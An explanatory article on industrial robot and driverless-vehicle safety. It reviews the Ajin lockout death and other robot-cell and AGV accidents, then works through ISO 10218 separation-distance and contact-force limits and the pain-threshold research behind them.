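In *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), OSHA announced that Ajin would pay more than $1.3 million. The announcement was premature, because the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission agreed later that month to review the decision. In its *Briefing Notice*, the Commission asked whether the judge was right to call the lockout violations wilful, to use the plea agreement as evidence, and to reject Ajin's claim that OSHA is biased against Korean employers. The Commission then went without enough members to decide cases. It was still one short in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025). The Ajin case was still listed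 in the *Commissioners Monthly Docket Report* (2026) for the end of May, so most of the civil penalty was not final almost ten years after Elsea died.

### Production targets and the time lockout takes

Elsea's team had a quota of 420 dashboard frames per shift and seldom made more than 350, according to Amber Meadows, who worked beside her. "We were always trying to make our numbers so we could go home," Meadows told Bloomberg. Elsea was working 12-hour shifts, seven days a week, hoping for a permanent job that would raise her pay from $8.75 to $10.50 an hour.

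David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, put much of the blame on Hyundai and Kia. He said their on-demand production targets were so high that suppliers' employees often had to work six or seven days a week, and that Ajin appeared to have cut corners on safety to meet the targets cheaply. During a visit to Korea in 2015, he had warned executives of both carmakers about conditions at their suppliers. A spokesman for Hyundai's Alabama operation replied that safety was a top priority there and that the company required suppliers to follow OSHA standards.

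Testimony in the civil case gives a rough idea of how much time lockout added. One operator said that changing welding tips took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two minutes without it. Meadows said she changed tips four or five times a day, spent about 30 seconds inside each time, and used the front gate when it was closer.

To make 420 frames in a 12-hour shift, the line had to finish one about every 1 minute 43 seconds. If the whole line had to wait, a two-minute lockout would lose slightly more than one frame, and lockouts for five tip changes would lose about six. The team was usually at least 70 frames short, or about two hours' work at the target pace. One operator could recover only a small part of that by skipping lockout, although the losses from lockout would add up across several operators and cells. Operators could also see the time they saved whenever they skipped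 lockout, and could do so for months without an accident.

This is fairly good evidence that work pressure contributed to Elsea's death, mainly by making people unwilling to wait for maintenance. It is weaker evidence that the quota caused the habit of skipping lockout. Nobody compared Ajin with a similar plant that had lower targets, and a worker might take the nearer gate even on a slow day. The evidence that managers tolerated the habit is much stronger, because they put it in writing.

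The machine's movement caused the injury. A slower line would have given the team less reason to enter the cell, but the arm would have been just as dangerous to anyone who did.

### How a robot can run with someone inside

The controls of a fenced cell usually treat a closed gate as a sign that the cell is empty. This is reasonable during normal production, but it can be wrong whenever someone has to go in to clear a jam or fix a sensor.

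In February 2019 a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents that summarises OSHA's account. This kind of interlock detects only the door's position, not whether someone is inside. The worker may have closed the door because the fault appeared only while the machine was running, but OSHA's brief account includes no explanation and no evidence that the worker was hurrying. Locking the door open would have prevented the injury, but it would also have made it impossible to watch the laser in operation.

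A light curtain has a similar weakness. It detects a person standing in its beams but may not detect that person after they have walked through. At Ajin, the curtains protected operators who reached in from the front but did not cover the place where Elsea was standing.

People inside a cell can also wrongly believe that the robot is shut off. An arm waiting for a signal is as still as one without power, so someone who did not see the shutdown cannot easily tell which it is. When several people go in together, each may assume that somebody else has made the cell safe. Elsea's supervisor gave this explanation, testifying, "I assumed that it was locked out." The judge found him an unreliable witness and rejected his claim that he had never seen anyone skip lockout before. The mistake he described is still plausible, and it is why Ajin's procedure required a lock from every person, so that a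 latecomer would not have to guess what the others had done.

A worker may also know that the robot is running. On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The arm came down and pushed the worker's head onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* takes these details from OSHA.

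Full lockout cannot protect a technician during such a test, because the test requires watching the robot move. The technician needs to either watch from outside the fence or use a mode in which the robot runs slowly and stops when they release a hand-held control. The robot in the 2018 case seems to have followed its program. Nobody has publicly explained why the worker stepped forward, so there is no good basis for blaming either work pressure or carelessness.

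Locking off one part of a line may not be enough if a robot can enter from the next part. Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia in Michigan, died in July 2015 while inspecting machinery where the plant assembled trailer-hitch parts, according to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*. Her husband's lawsuit, which TechRepublic quotes, alleged that a robot crossed from a neighbouring section into hers, where it was not supposed to be, and crushed her head.

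OSHA found that the plant was not using lockout when Holbrook went in and fined the employer $7,000, Food Manufacturing reported. If the lawsuit's account is correct, locking off only her own section might not have saved her, because the danger came from the one next to it. The courts did not reach that question in the rulings Law360 describes. A judge dismissed the claims against one robot maker in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, and in 2021 released Flex-N-Gate, a car-parts company, because state law blocked the negligence claims. The claims about the machine therefore remain allegations, and there is no evidence about production pressure comparable to OSHA's finding on lockout.

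A robot can also move after the power is off. Heavy arms often have springs or counterweights, which can release energy when someone takes the robot apart. This is why OSHA's lockout rule covers stored energy as well as unexpected start-ups.

A lawsuit filed on 19 September 2025 against Tesla and the robot maker FANUC appears to involve this kind of hazard. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, says that in July 2023 he was helping a Tesla engineer disassemble a FANUC robot at the Fremont, California, plant when the robot's arm struck him and knocked him unconscious. In the complaint, according to Manufacturing Dive, he compares the force to that of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds. He is seeking $51 million.

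Hinterdobler alleges that Tesla did not make sure the robot was de-energised, secured and stable, and that FANUC designed it negligently and gave inadequate safety instructions. According to The Independent, he also claims the robot had been placed in an area not meant for such equipment. Neither company had filed a formal response when the suit was first reported, according to Carscoops' *Worker Says Tesla Robot Knocked Him Out*. These are one side's claims. They concern the robot's movement and the companies' preparation for the job, and none is clearly about the pace of work.

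### Worker error or design

Most of these accidents can be described as worker error, since someone entered a prohibited area, and investigators have taken that view from the start. Robert Williams is usually named as the first person killed by a robot. He died in January 1979 at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. By most accounts, he had climbed into a storage rack to fetch castings by hand when part of the automated retrieval system hit him. The machine moved as it would have if nobody had been there. Williams was doing a job that the system should have done, which suggests that the need to keep parts moving played some role.

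The 1984 death of a Michigan die-casting operator is much better documented. In *Robot-Related Fatality Involving a U.S. Manufacturing Plant Employee* (1986), NIOSH investigators Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin concluded that the major factor "may have been the victim's behavior". They had good reasons, since he had been warned in a recent course and by his colleagues not to enter while the robot was running.

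But their own description of the workstation supports a different reading. The safety rail had gaps of 32 and 19 inches, so he could have walked in. The robot was second-hand, and a steel "safety pole" stood beside it to stop the arm if it swung out of control. The rear of the robot pinned the operator against this pole. Neither he nor the managers had recognised that a person could get trapped there, so training could hardly have warned him about it.

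The robot stalled against his chest and kept pushing toward the end of its programmed movement. A worker at the next machine went to look only after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues could not free him with the robot's hand-held programming unit and had to fetch another from a second robot. He died five days later. Sanderson and colleagues recommended installing full fencing and no longer using safety poles, and suggested software that would reverse the robot when it met an obstruction. Such software might have saved him even after he had broken the rule.

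Work pressure is harder to assess in this case. Employees had been working six and sometimes seven days a week, and the accident happened on a Saturday. Several colleagues thought the worker had gone in to blow scrap metal off the floor, but the investigators were not certain of his reason. OSHA's *Robotics* page is more definite, saying that he went in to do maintenance.

Sanderson and colleagues noticed that four earlier deaths in Japan were similar. The victims were experienced workers who broke or bypassed a safety measure when they went in to fix something, and the robot pushed them against other equipment. One had climbed a fence while the robot was running. Another died because a colleague started a welding robot without realising he was inside. The death of the 18-year-old in December 2024 was similar, since a co-worker had reset the machine. Calling these deaths "worker error" doesn't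 explain which worker made the error, or why one person could start the robot without knowing whether the cell was empty.

One young operator's carelessness can't explain the death at Ajin, because everyone who entered the cell, including two superiors, left the gate unlocked. Elsea had been there for three months and was doing what the people in charge of her did. The judge noted that workers on the video did not hesitate or look around to see whether a supervisor was watching. The strongest evidence for worker error is that the procedure would have worked, as Elsea's supervisor conceded that a single lock from any of the people who entered would have kept the arm from moving.

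The same decision also covers Ajin's welding presses, and its reasoning there implies that a guard has to protect people who make ordinary mistakes. Three operators had hurt their fingers, in separate years, when they reached in to remove an extra nut and accidentally pressed the foot pedal. The supervisor agreed that the company's approach made employees responsible for avoiding injury. The judge rejected this approach, citing an appeals court's view that common human errors such as distraction "are part of the basis for the standards in the first place".

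Lockout, like any procedure, cannot meet that test. It is still essential for repairs, but workers will probably skip it if routine jobs require it many times a day. At Ajin, designers could have reduced entries by putting every sensor within reach of the front opening or keeping welding dust off the sensors. Managers could also have allowed time for lockout when setting the quota.

Better design has limits too. People climb fences, and the pole in the 1984 case was there as a safety measure. Controls that detect people directly would help. Sanderson and colleagues reported in 1986 that NIOSH was sponsoring a system that combined a light curtain, a pressure-sensitive mat and an ultrasonic sensor to find anyone within a robot's range. A working system of this kind could have kept the arm at Ajin from starting while people were inside the cell. It might not have helped the worker in 2018, who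 needed the robots running to check the repair.

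## Robots that share space with people: the limits in ISO 10218

When a robot has no fence around it, people have to set numerical limits on how close someone may come while the arm is moving, how fast the arm may move, and how hard it may press on a chest or a finger. Most of these limits come from ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies.

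A BMW factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, was an early user of robots without fences. In 2012, it introduced a slow-moving robot that glued insulating material onto car doors while a worker held the material in place (Murashov, Hearl and Howard, *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, 2016). This job would have been impossible if the robot had to stop whenever someone came close.

Injury records don't help much in judging such limits, because the largest US dataset, the Ohio claims, usually doesn't show whether a robot had a cage. The useful evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers have pressed probes against volunteers and driven robot arms into force gauges.

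### Why the standard drops the term "collaborative robot"

An industry association and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published the first US robot safety standard, R15.06, in 1986. ISO 10218 grew out of the 1999 edition of that standard. In 2016 ISO added a specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits for robots that work among people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of it. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* reports that Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223.

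ISO used to define a collaborative robot as one "designed for direct interaction with a human". In the new Part 2, ISO (2025) drops the term, arguing that engineers can design and test an application as collaborative, but not a robot by itself. An application includes the arm, its tool, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment. ISO notes, for example, that a small load such as a hot metal bolt can be harmful while a large box of paper tissues is harmless.

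The change also addresses a practical danger. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that people who believe these arms are inherently safe may not install adequate controls.

Part 2 applies to workplaces closed to the public. It excludes the movement of mobile platforms, so driverless vehicles and walking robots need other standards.

A3, the automation industry's trade association, describes the US version, R15.06-2025, as the national adoption of both ISO parts. A third part, written in the United States, covers the companies that use robots. A3 added it because ISO standards do not address user requirements, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*.

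None of these documents is a law. In the United States, R15.06 is a voluntary standard, and OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. But employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously harm someone, and OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised. A company that ignores R15.06 therefore takes a legal risk, though an inspector can't fine it just for not following the standard. Customers can also make compliance a condition of a contract.

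Even for a company that chooses to comply, the limits on force and pressure are only guidance, because they are in an informative annex. The method for calculating a safe distance is in a normative annex, which makes it part of the requirements. This difference seems reasonable, because the evidence for the force and pressure limits is much weaker.

### Keeping a distance

Stopping a robot before an approaching person can reach it is called speed and separation monitoring. The formula for the smallest safe gap adds up everything that can shrink the gap between the moment the sensors detect the person and the moment the robot is still:

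distance = walking speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

The margins allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing area before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives this reach allowance as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, the allowance is 128 millimetres. According to the same paper, a related standard, ISO 13855, sets the approach speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand.

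Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot moves 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the required distance is 1.09 metres.

Doubling the robot's speed nearly doubles this distance. If the brakes slow the arm at the same rate, it takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while braking.

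| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Margin | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |

The floor space needed rises even faster. If the arm can reach 0.8 metres in every direction, the circle that people must stay out of grows from about 11 square metres at 1 metre per second to about 27 at 2 metres per second. A factory short of space may be better off with a slower robot.

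Published figures for real robots are of the same order. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second.

Underestimating the times in the calculation makes the distance too short. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that engineers have to use worst-case times, including software delays and hardware faults. In the example above, if a camera system occasionally took an extra 0.2 seconds to react, the person and the robot would get another 0.52 metres closer, well over twice the margin. The paper leaves the robot's stopping distance out of its own calculation because its system is meant to slow the robot instead of stopping it. The resulting shorter distance is safe only if the robot has slowed enough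 to touch the person harmlessly by the time they meet.

The formula also gives too short a distance for someone who is running. At 3 metres per second, a person would cover 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop, rather than the 0.64 metres the formula allows for.

The monitoring usually depends on equipment outside the robot, according to *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross's guidance for the US standards agency NIST. Most factories use light curtains or scanners that watch fixed zones. These detect that something has entered a zone but not whether it is a head or a hand.

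In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) tried a more flexible system on a KUKA arm that can run at up to 1 metre per second. A depth camera and image-recognition software located points on the operator's body, such as the nose, eyes and hips. A point has no size, so they added the distance from each point to the furthest nearby part of the body.

The arm performed best when it ran at full speed until the operator came close, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, a speed at which a touch would be acceptable. It stopped only if the operator's head came too near. But the camera and software were not safety-rated, so a factory could not have relied on them for protection. They also tracked only the upper body and hips, on the assumption that the operator would behave normally.

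### Limiting the force of a touch

In jobs like BMW's, contact is likely, so designers use power and force limiting, which is meant to keep any contact below the level at which pain begins.

The calculation treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the part of the robot that takes part in the impact, the other is the part of the body it hits, and the spring is the soft tissue that gets squeezed. The force is greatest when the tissue is most compressed, and at that moment the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost up to then is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they met and μ is their reduced mass:

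μ = (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass)

That energy is now in the spring, which stores F²/2k when it pushes back with force F and has stiffness k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within a limit F:

v = F/√(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for each part of the body. The chest is given a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The limit for slow, sustained pressure on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. For contact lasting less than half a second, the specification doubles the limit, except on the head and face, so a brief blow to the chest may reach 280 newtons.

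If the robot's effective mass is 12 kilograms, the reduced mass is 480 ÷ 52 = 9.23 kilograms. The speed limit is then 280 ÷ √(9.23 × 25,000), or about 0.58 metres per second, roughly a third of walking pace.

The formula uses the speed at which the person and the robot approach each other, so someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the chest limit. Suresh and colleagues found many Ohio claims in which the worker struck against something, so such collisions aren't unusual. No limit on the robot's speed can prevent them, but padding and rounded edges help.

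The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, but the true value depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Zanella and colleagues note that the estimate is often too cautious but can be too low in some positions, which makes the calculated speed limit too high.

The limits vary greatly across the body. For a small Franka Panda arm with no tool attached, Zanella and colleagues calculated average speed limits of 2.2 metres per second for brief contact with a hand and 0.22 for the face. Most installations can't detect which part of the body the arm might hit, so their designers have to assume the face. If designers also use the simple estimate of the robot's mass and allow for someone being trapped, the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second.

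Few production managers would choose such a slow robot, so there is pressure to assume that contact with the face will not happen. That may be fair if the arm works at waist height, but it is a less safe assumption if workers sometimes bend down to look at a part or pick up something they dropped.

### A trapped hand

When a robot arm hits a hand that is free to move, the hand moves away, which softens the blow. If the hand is caught between the arm and a table, it cannot move. In the formula, this is equivalent to giving the hand infinite mass, so the reduced mass equals the robot's full effective mass.

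The table applies the formula to the same 12-kilogram robot. The figures for free contact use the limits for brief contact, and those for trapping use the lower limits for sustained pressure.

| Body part | Limit for sustained pressure | Effective mass | Speed limit, free to move | Speed limit, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
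| Upper arm | 150 N | 3 kg | 1.12 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

The limit falls by a little over half for the chest and by almost nine-tenths for the hand. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for only part of these reductions. For trapping, it uses the lower force limit but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms, as if the hand could still recoil. This gives a limit of 0.68 metres per second for the same robot, more than four times the physical limit for a trapped hand.

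Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk in these cases, especially for the neck, arms and hands. ISO left the contact limits unchanged in the 2025 edition. Any underestimate matters because hands are the part of the body most likely to be near the tool. A designer can avoid the problem by using the stricter formula or, better, by leaving enough room around the robot's arm that a hand cannot get caught.

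The simple model leaves out any action by the controller during the impact, so it may overestimate how hard a robot presses if the robot detects contact early and backs away.

### How researchers measured pain

The pressure limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz that tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. Researchers pushed a small probe slowly against each point until the person felt pain. The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary because they came from a survey of earlier literature and nobody had verified them by experiment.

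Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements on 112 people. To simulate trapping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a probe into the volunteer's body at 1 millimetre per second, and the volunteer released it with a hand switch when the pressure began to hurt. To simulate impacts, they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, about the effective mass of a robot arm. They increased its speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer reported pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the impact.

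The researchers left out the neck muscle because doctors feared that an impact there could damage important nerves, so data are missing for one of the places where a mistake would be most serious. They also found that pain thresholds differed between men and women in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some workers better than others.

Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, measured the pressure at which 40 healthy men in their twenties began to feel pain and the most pressure they could bear. They argue that limits set at the onset of pain can be too cautious and may reduce productivity. But the volunteers differed considerably in when they began to feel pain, so a robot that stays within a single limit could still hurt a more sensitive worker. The study was also small and tested only slowly applied pressure on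 people who were well rested and had eaten.

Limits based on pain are cautious, because pain generally begins well before injury. In their first tests, on arms and legs, Behrens and colleagues confirmed that the forces that caused pain were significantly lower than those that could cause injury. A limit that is slightly too high to prevent pain may therefore still prevent injury.

The doubled limit for brief contact also has some support. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* states that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in pinching before it hurts. But its experiments covered only two places on the body, and most earlier studies tested only pinching or clamping.

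None of these studies covers a worker whom a robot touches many times a shift. Zanella and colleagues point out that prolonged contact, such as carrying a part together with a robot, could cause strain or overuse injuries that existing standards do not address. A worker could develop a sore shoulder this way even if no single touch was painful.

### Sharp tools

The same force does more damage through a smaller area, so the standard limits pressure as well as force. When pressure is the tighter limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. If a new gripper has an edge with a quarter of the old one's contact area, the permitted speed also falls to a quarter.

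The calculation is not useful for a knife or a needle. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface. Their tests on volunteers used only a rounded aluminium block and a foam-covered disc, so the results can't justify letting a robot carry a blade near people at any speed. The designer has to cover the blade or keep people away from it.

Fixed equipment can be just as dangerous. In the 2018 death described earlier, the robot pushed a worker's head onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. That robot was in a cell, but a force-limited arm could also push someone onto a sharp object, and a limit based on the arm's smooth surface would not account for that danger.

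### Forces from real robots

Measurements on real arms show that the formula is only a rough guide. For *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force gauge. The force varied by more than 100 percent across the workspace and was higher near the robot's base and at lower heights. The specification's formulas significantly underestimated the force in some cases and overestimated it in others.

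One measurement at a convenient spot is therefore not enough to approve a whole application. The installer needs to test the places where contact is most likely and those where the arm hits hardest. To reduce this work, Svarny and colleagues fit a model to a limited number of measurements and use it to predict the force elsewhere.

*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second, tested against the 140-newton limit for sustained contact. The force averaged 98 newtons, with a spread of 44. The researchers had added foam to the gauge and estimate that without it the average would have been 117 newtons, with a spread of 53. They conclude that the robot was safe under the ISO standard.

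The averages do not support that conclusion, because the limit applies to each contact. If the spread is a standard deviation and the forces were roughly normally distributed, about one impact in six exceeded 140 newtons, or about one in three without the foam. Some of the variation may have come from the gauge, which is sensitive to where and at what angle the arm hits it. Even so, a company that approved a robot on the average alone could be exposing workers to forces above the limit every day.

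### Performance levels

A speed limit doesn't protect people if the circuit that enforces it fails. The performance level, the grade from a to e introduced earlier, measures how unlikely such a failure is. Engineers work out this level from how often the parts fail, whether a second channel can take over, and how many faults the system detects by itself.

Under ISO 13849-1, which defines the grades, a level d function has between one and ten dangerous failures per ten million hours, and a level e function has between one and ten per hundred million. A company with 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, could expect a given safety function to fail dangerously up to six times a year at level d, and at most once every year or two at level e. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone notices the failure.

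The grade applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes, so a highly reliable scanner connected to an unproven controller does not make a reliable system.

The 2025 edition is much more explicit about which functions need this treatment. Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that Class I robots must have their maximum force tested. All others belong to Class II, which has stricter reliability requirements. IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II.

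A high performance level does not mean the limit is correct. If an installer enters 1.5 metres per second where the calculation gives 0.58, a level e function will reliably enforce the wrong speed.

### Changes after installation

In the model, force rises in proportion to speed. If a supervisor raises the robot's speed from 0.58 to 0.8 metres per second to meet a new target, the force of a blow to the chest rises from 280 newtons to about 384. The robot makes more parts but looks much the same, so people may not notice the higher force until the robot hits someone.

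A new gripper can change the risk in less obvious ways. If the gripper and its load weigh 4 kilograms more, the speed limit for contact with the chest falls only from 0.58 to 0.52 metres per second. A narrower edge on the gripper could lower the limit far more. A heavier tool also takes longer to stop, which increases the distance needed for separation monitoring. Many arms detect collisions from the load on their joints, so an out-of-date weight setting can make detection less accurate.

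The 2025 edition has separate clauses on the payload setting, the position of the tool's tip, and checks of safety settings and contact limits. These clauses are mainly for the people who design and install the application. The American Part 3, for users, matters because the person who later changes the gripper usually works for the company that bought the application.

The checksum comparison that OSHA suggests would reveal the supervisor's change if the speed limit is one of the stored safety settings. It would not reveal a new gripper if nobody had updated the settings, because the checksum would stay the same. To find that problem, someone has to look at the tool and measure the contact force again.

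## Driverless vehicles that left their safe area

A driverless vehicle does not work inside a fenced cell, so it is limited mostly by a map of where it may go and sensors that stop it when something is in the way. People can change the map at a computer. In 2019, a change like this led an automated guided vehicle to set down a pallet of tile where a woman was working.

### Maps, scanners and restart rules

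Many laser-guided vehicles work out their position from reflectors mounted around the building. Others match their scanner's readings against a stored map of the surroundings. Cecchetto notes in a University of Padua thesis that the paths are virtual in both cases, and that the second method is quick to modify because little in the building has to change. But people on the factory floor cannot see that a boundary has been deleted or a speed limit raised.

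The map contains the routes, the places to pick up and set down loads, and the areas the vehicle must keep out of. Central software often decides which vehicle goes where. *AGV*, a product page from the manufacturer System Ceramics, describes a wireless "Supervisor" program that collects information from a tile factory's production lines and sends the vehicles instructions. Such a program optimises only the narrow task of finding a place for each pallet, and it cannot distinguish a spot where someone works from an empty one unless its data include that person.

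Sensors are the second limit. A laser scanner, usually mounted near the floor, measures the distance to nearby objects, and engineers define two fields within its range. When something enters the outer warning field, the vehicle slows down or sounds an alarm. When something enters the inner stop field, it brakes. The stop field has to be longer than the vehicle's stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

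Suppose a vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.3 metres before it starts braking and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs about 1.43 metres to stop. If a load doubles the vehicle's total weight and the braking force stays the same, the stopping distance rises to 2.55 metres. A protective field long enough for an empty vehicle can therefore be much too short for a loaded one. Engineers can store several fields and have the vehicle switch between them, or use one long enough for the worst case.

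A vehicle also has to get close to some objects. To put one pallet next to another, it may need to shrink or switch off part of the stop field so that it doesn't stop for the neighbouring pallet. Anyone standing in the area that part normally covers is then less protected.

A scanner that scans a plane near the floor can also miss things above it. In September 2021, a pole carried by an AGV hit a UPS worker in the chest in Arlington, Texas, according to an OSHA severe injury report republished by the website RecallCheck. The report's short narrative doesn't mention the AGV's sensors, but a long load can stick out beyond the area that sensors cover.

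Some vehicles also have a pressure-sensitive bumper that stops them when it touches something. Another manufacturer's page, TecnoFerrari's *AGVs for ceramic handling*, lists bumpers along with 360-degree laser scanners, 3D sensors and warning devices. A bumper helps only if the vehicle is moving slowly enough to stop before its rigid parts reach the person, and it doesn't protect someone under a raised fork.

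The restart rule determines what a vehicle does after the obstacle has gone. Automatic restart is useful where people often cross a vehicle's path. If 20 vehicles each stopped 30 times a shift and a worker needed one minute to reset each stop, the resets would take ten hours of work per shift. But automatic restart is dangerous when someone has to remove the obstacle by hand, because that person is next to the vehicle when it starts moving.

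### A zone changed to "free"

On 24 May 2019, a woman was putting labels on pallets beside an automated guided vehicle (AGV) made by Messersi. Someone had changed the vehicle's software to mark this area, which it had previously excluded, as "free". The AGV placed a pallet of sorted tile there and pinned her between two pallets, dislocating and fracturing her hip. A co-worker tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The woman needed hospital treatment. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* takes this account from OSHA summary 116785.015.

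According to OSHA's *Investigation Summaries*, the agency writes these summaries after an inspection, so an inspector probably looked into the accident. The published account does not name the employer or mention a citation. It also leaves out who changed the software, when and why, and whether anyone told the woman.

Even so, it is fairly clear that the map failed first, because the vehicle went where the map allowed. The map might have included the area because a production planner wanted more storage space, or because a technician or the supplier's engineer was fixing a route. "Free" is a sensible label for a storage space with no pallet in it, but it doesn't indicate whether a person works there.

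Someone should have visited the area before the new map took effect. A second person could have compared the old and new maps, found out why the area had been excluded, and watched the first delivery. Nothing in OSHA's account suggests that anyone did this. Advice to pedestrians would have been a poor substitute. Weekly Safety, a training company, tells people to look carefully around corners and keep a safe distance from AGVs, but this woman was doing her job where the vehicle had previously been barred.

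The scanners should have been a backup, but the account does not explain why they failed to protect her. The load may have blocked their view, or the vehicle may have reduced its stop field to set down the pallet. Whoever opened the zone may have assumed that the sensors would stop the vehicle if anyone was there, and so removed the limit that was keeping her safe.

OSHA's wording about the emergency stop is ambiguous. The button may have been broken, the co-worker may not have pressed it properly, or the vehicle may have stopped without releasing her, as the robot did at Ajin. Normal operation doesn't use the emergency stop, so a broken one can go unnoticed for months unless someone tests it. The Texas Department of Insurance's guide to inspecting warehouse equipment includes a sample checklist for AGVs and autonomous mobile robots.

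The checksum comparison that OSHA suggests for robot settings would be less useful for a map like this one. If a plant redraws its routes every week, the checksum will change every week for harmless reasons, and people will stop investigating the changes. It would be better to store the exclusion zones separately and let planners edit only the routes. Planners could then send vehicles to a new row of storage, but not into someone's work area.

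### A forklift that restarted when its path cleared

On 9 December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a bottled-water plant in Washington State. He had worked there for about a year. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme, describes the accident. The programme investigates work deaths with NIOSH funding. The report's narrative is based on preliminary data and is not a final finding on the cause.

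The plant's forklifts carried pallets of bottles. When a forklift's sensors detected an object or person in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. In its manual, the manufacturer instructed workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing the obstacle, which would keep the forklift still until someone reset it by hand. Otherwise, the forklift would start again as soon as the obstacle was gone.

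Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. Employees called them "stringers" and said the strips frequently set off the alarm. Investigators believe the coordinator heard an alarm and tried to pull a strip from under the raised forks without triggering an emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was out of the way, the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.

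Another worker heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse, and saw the coordinator slumped over the forklift. The forklift then started moving again, and the worker ran over and triggered the emergency stop. The coordinator had severe chest and jaw injuries and died in hospital. Nobody seems to have seen the forks come down, so investigators reconstructed the earlier steps. Their account is convincing because it fits the position of his body and the way the forklift normally restarted.

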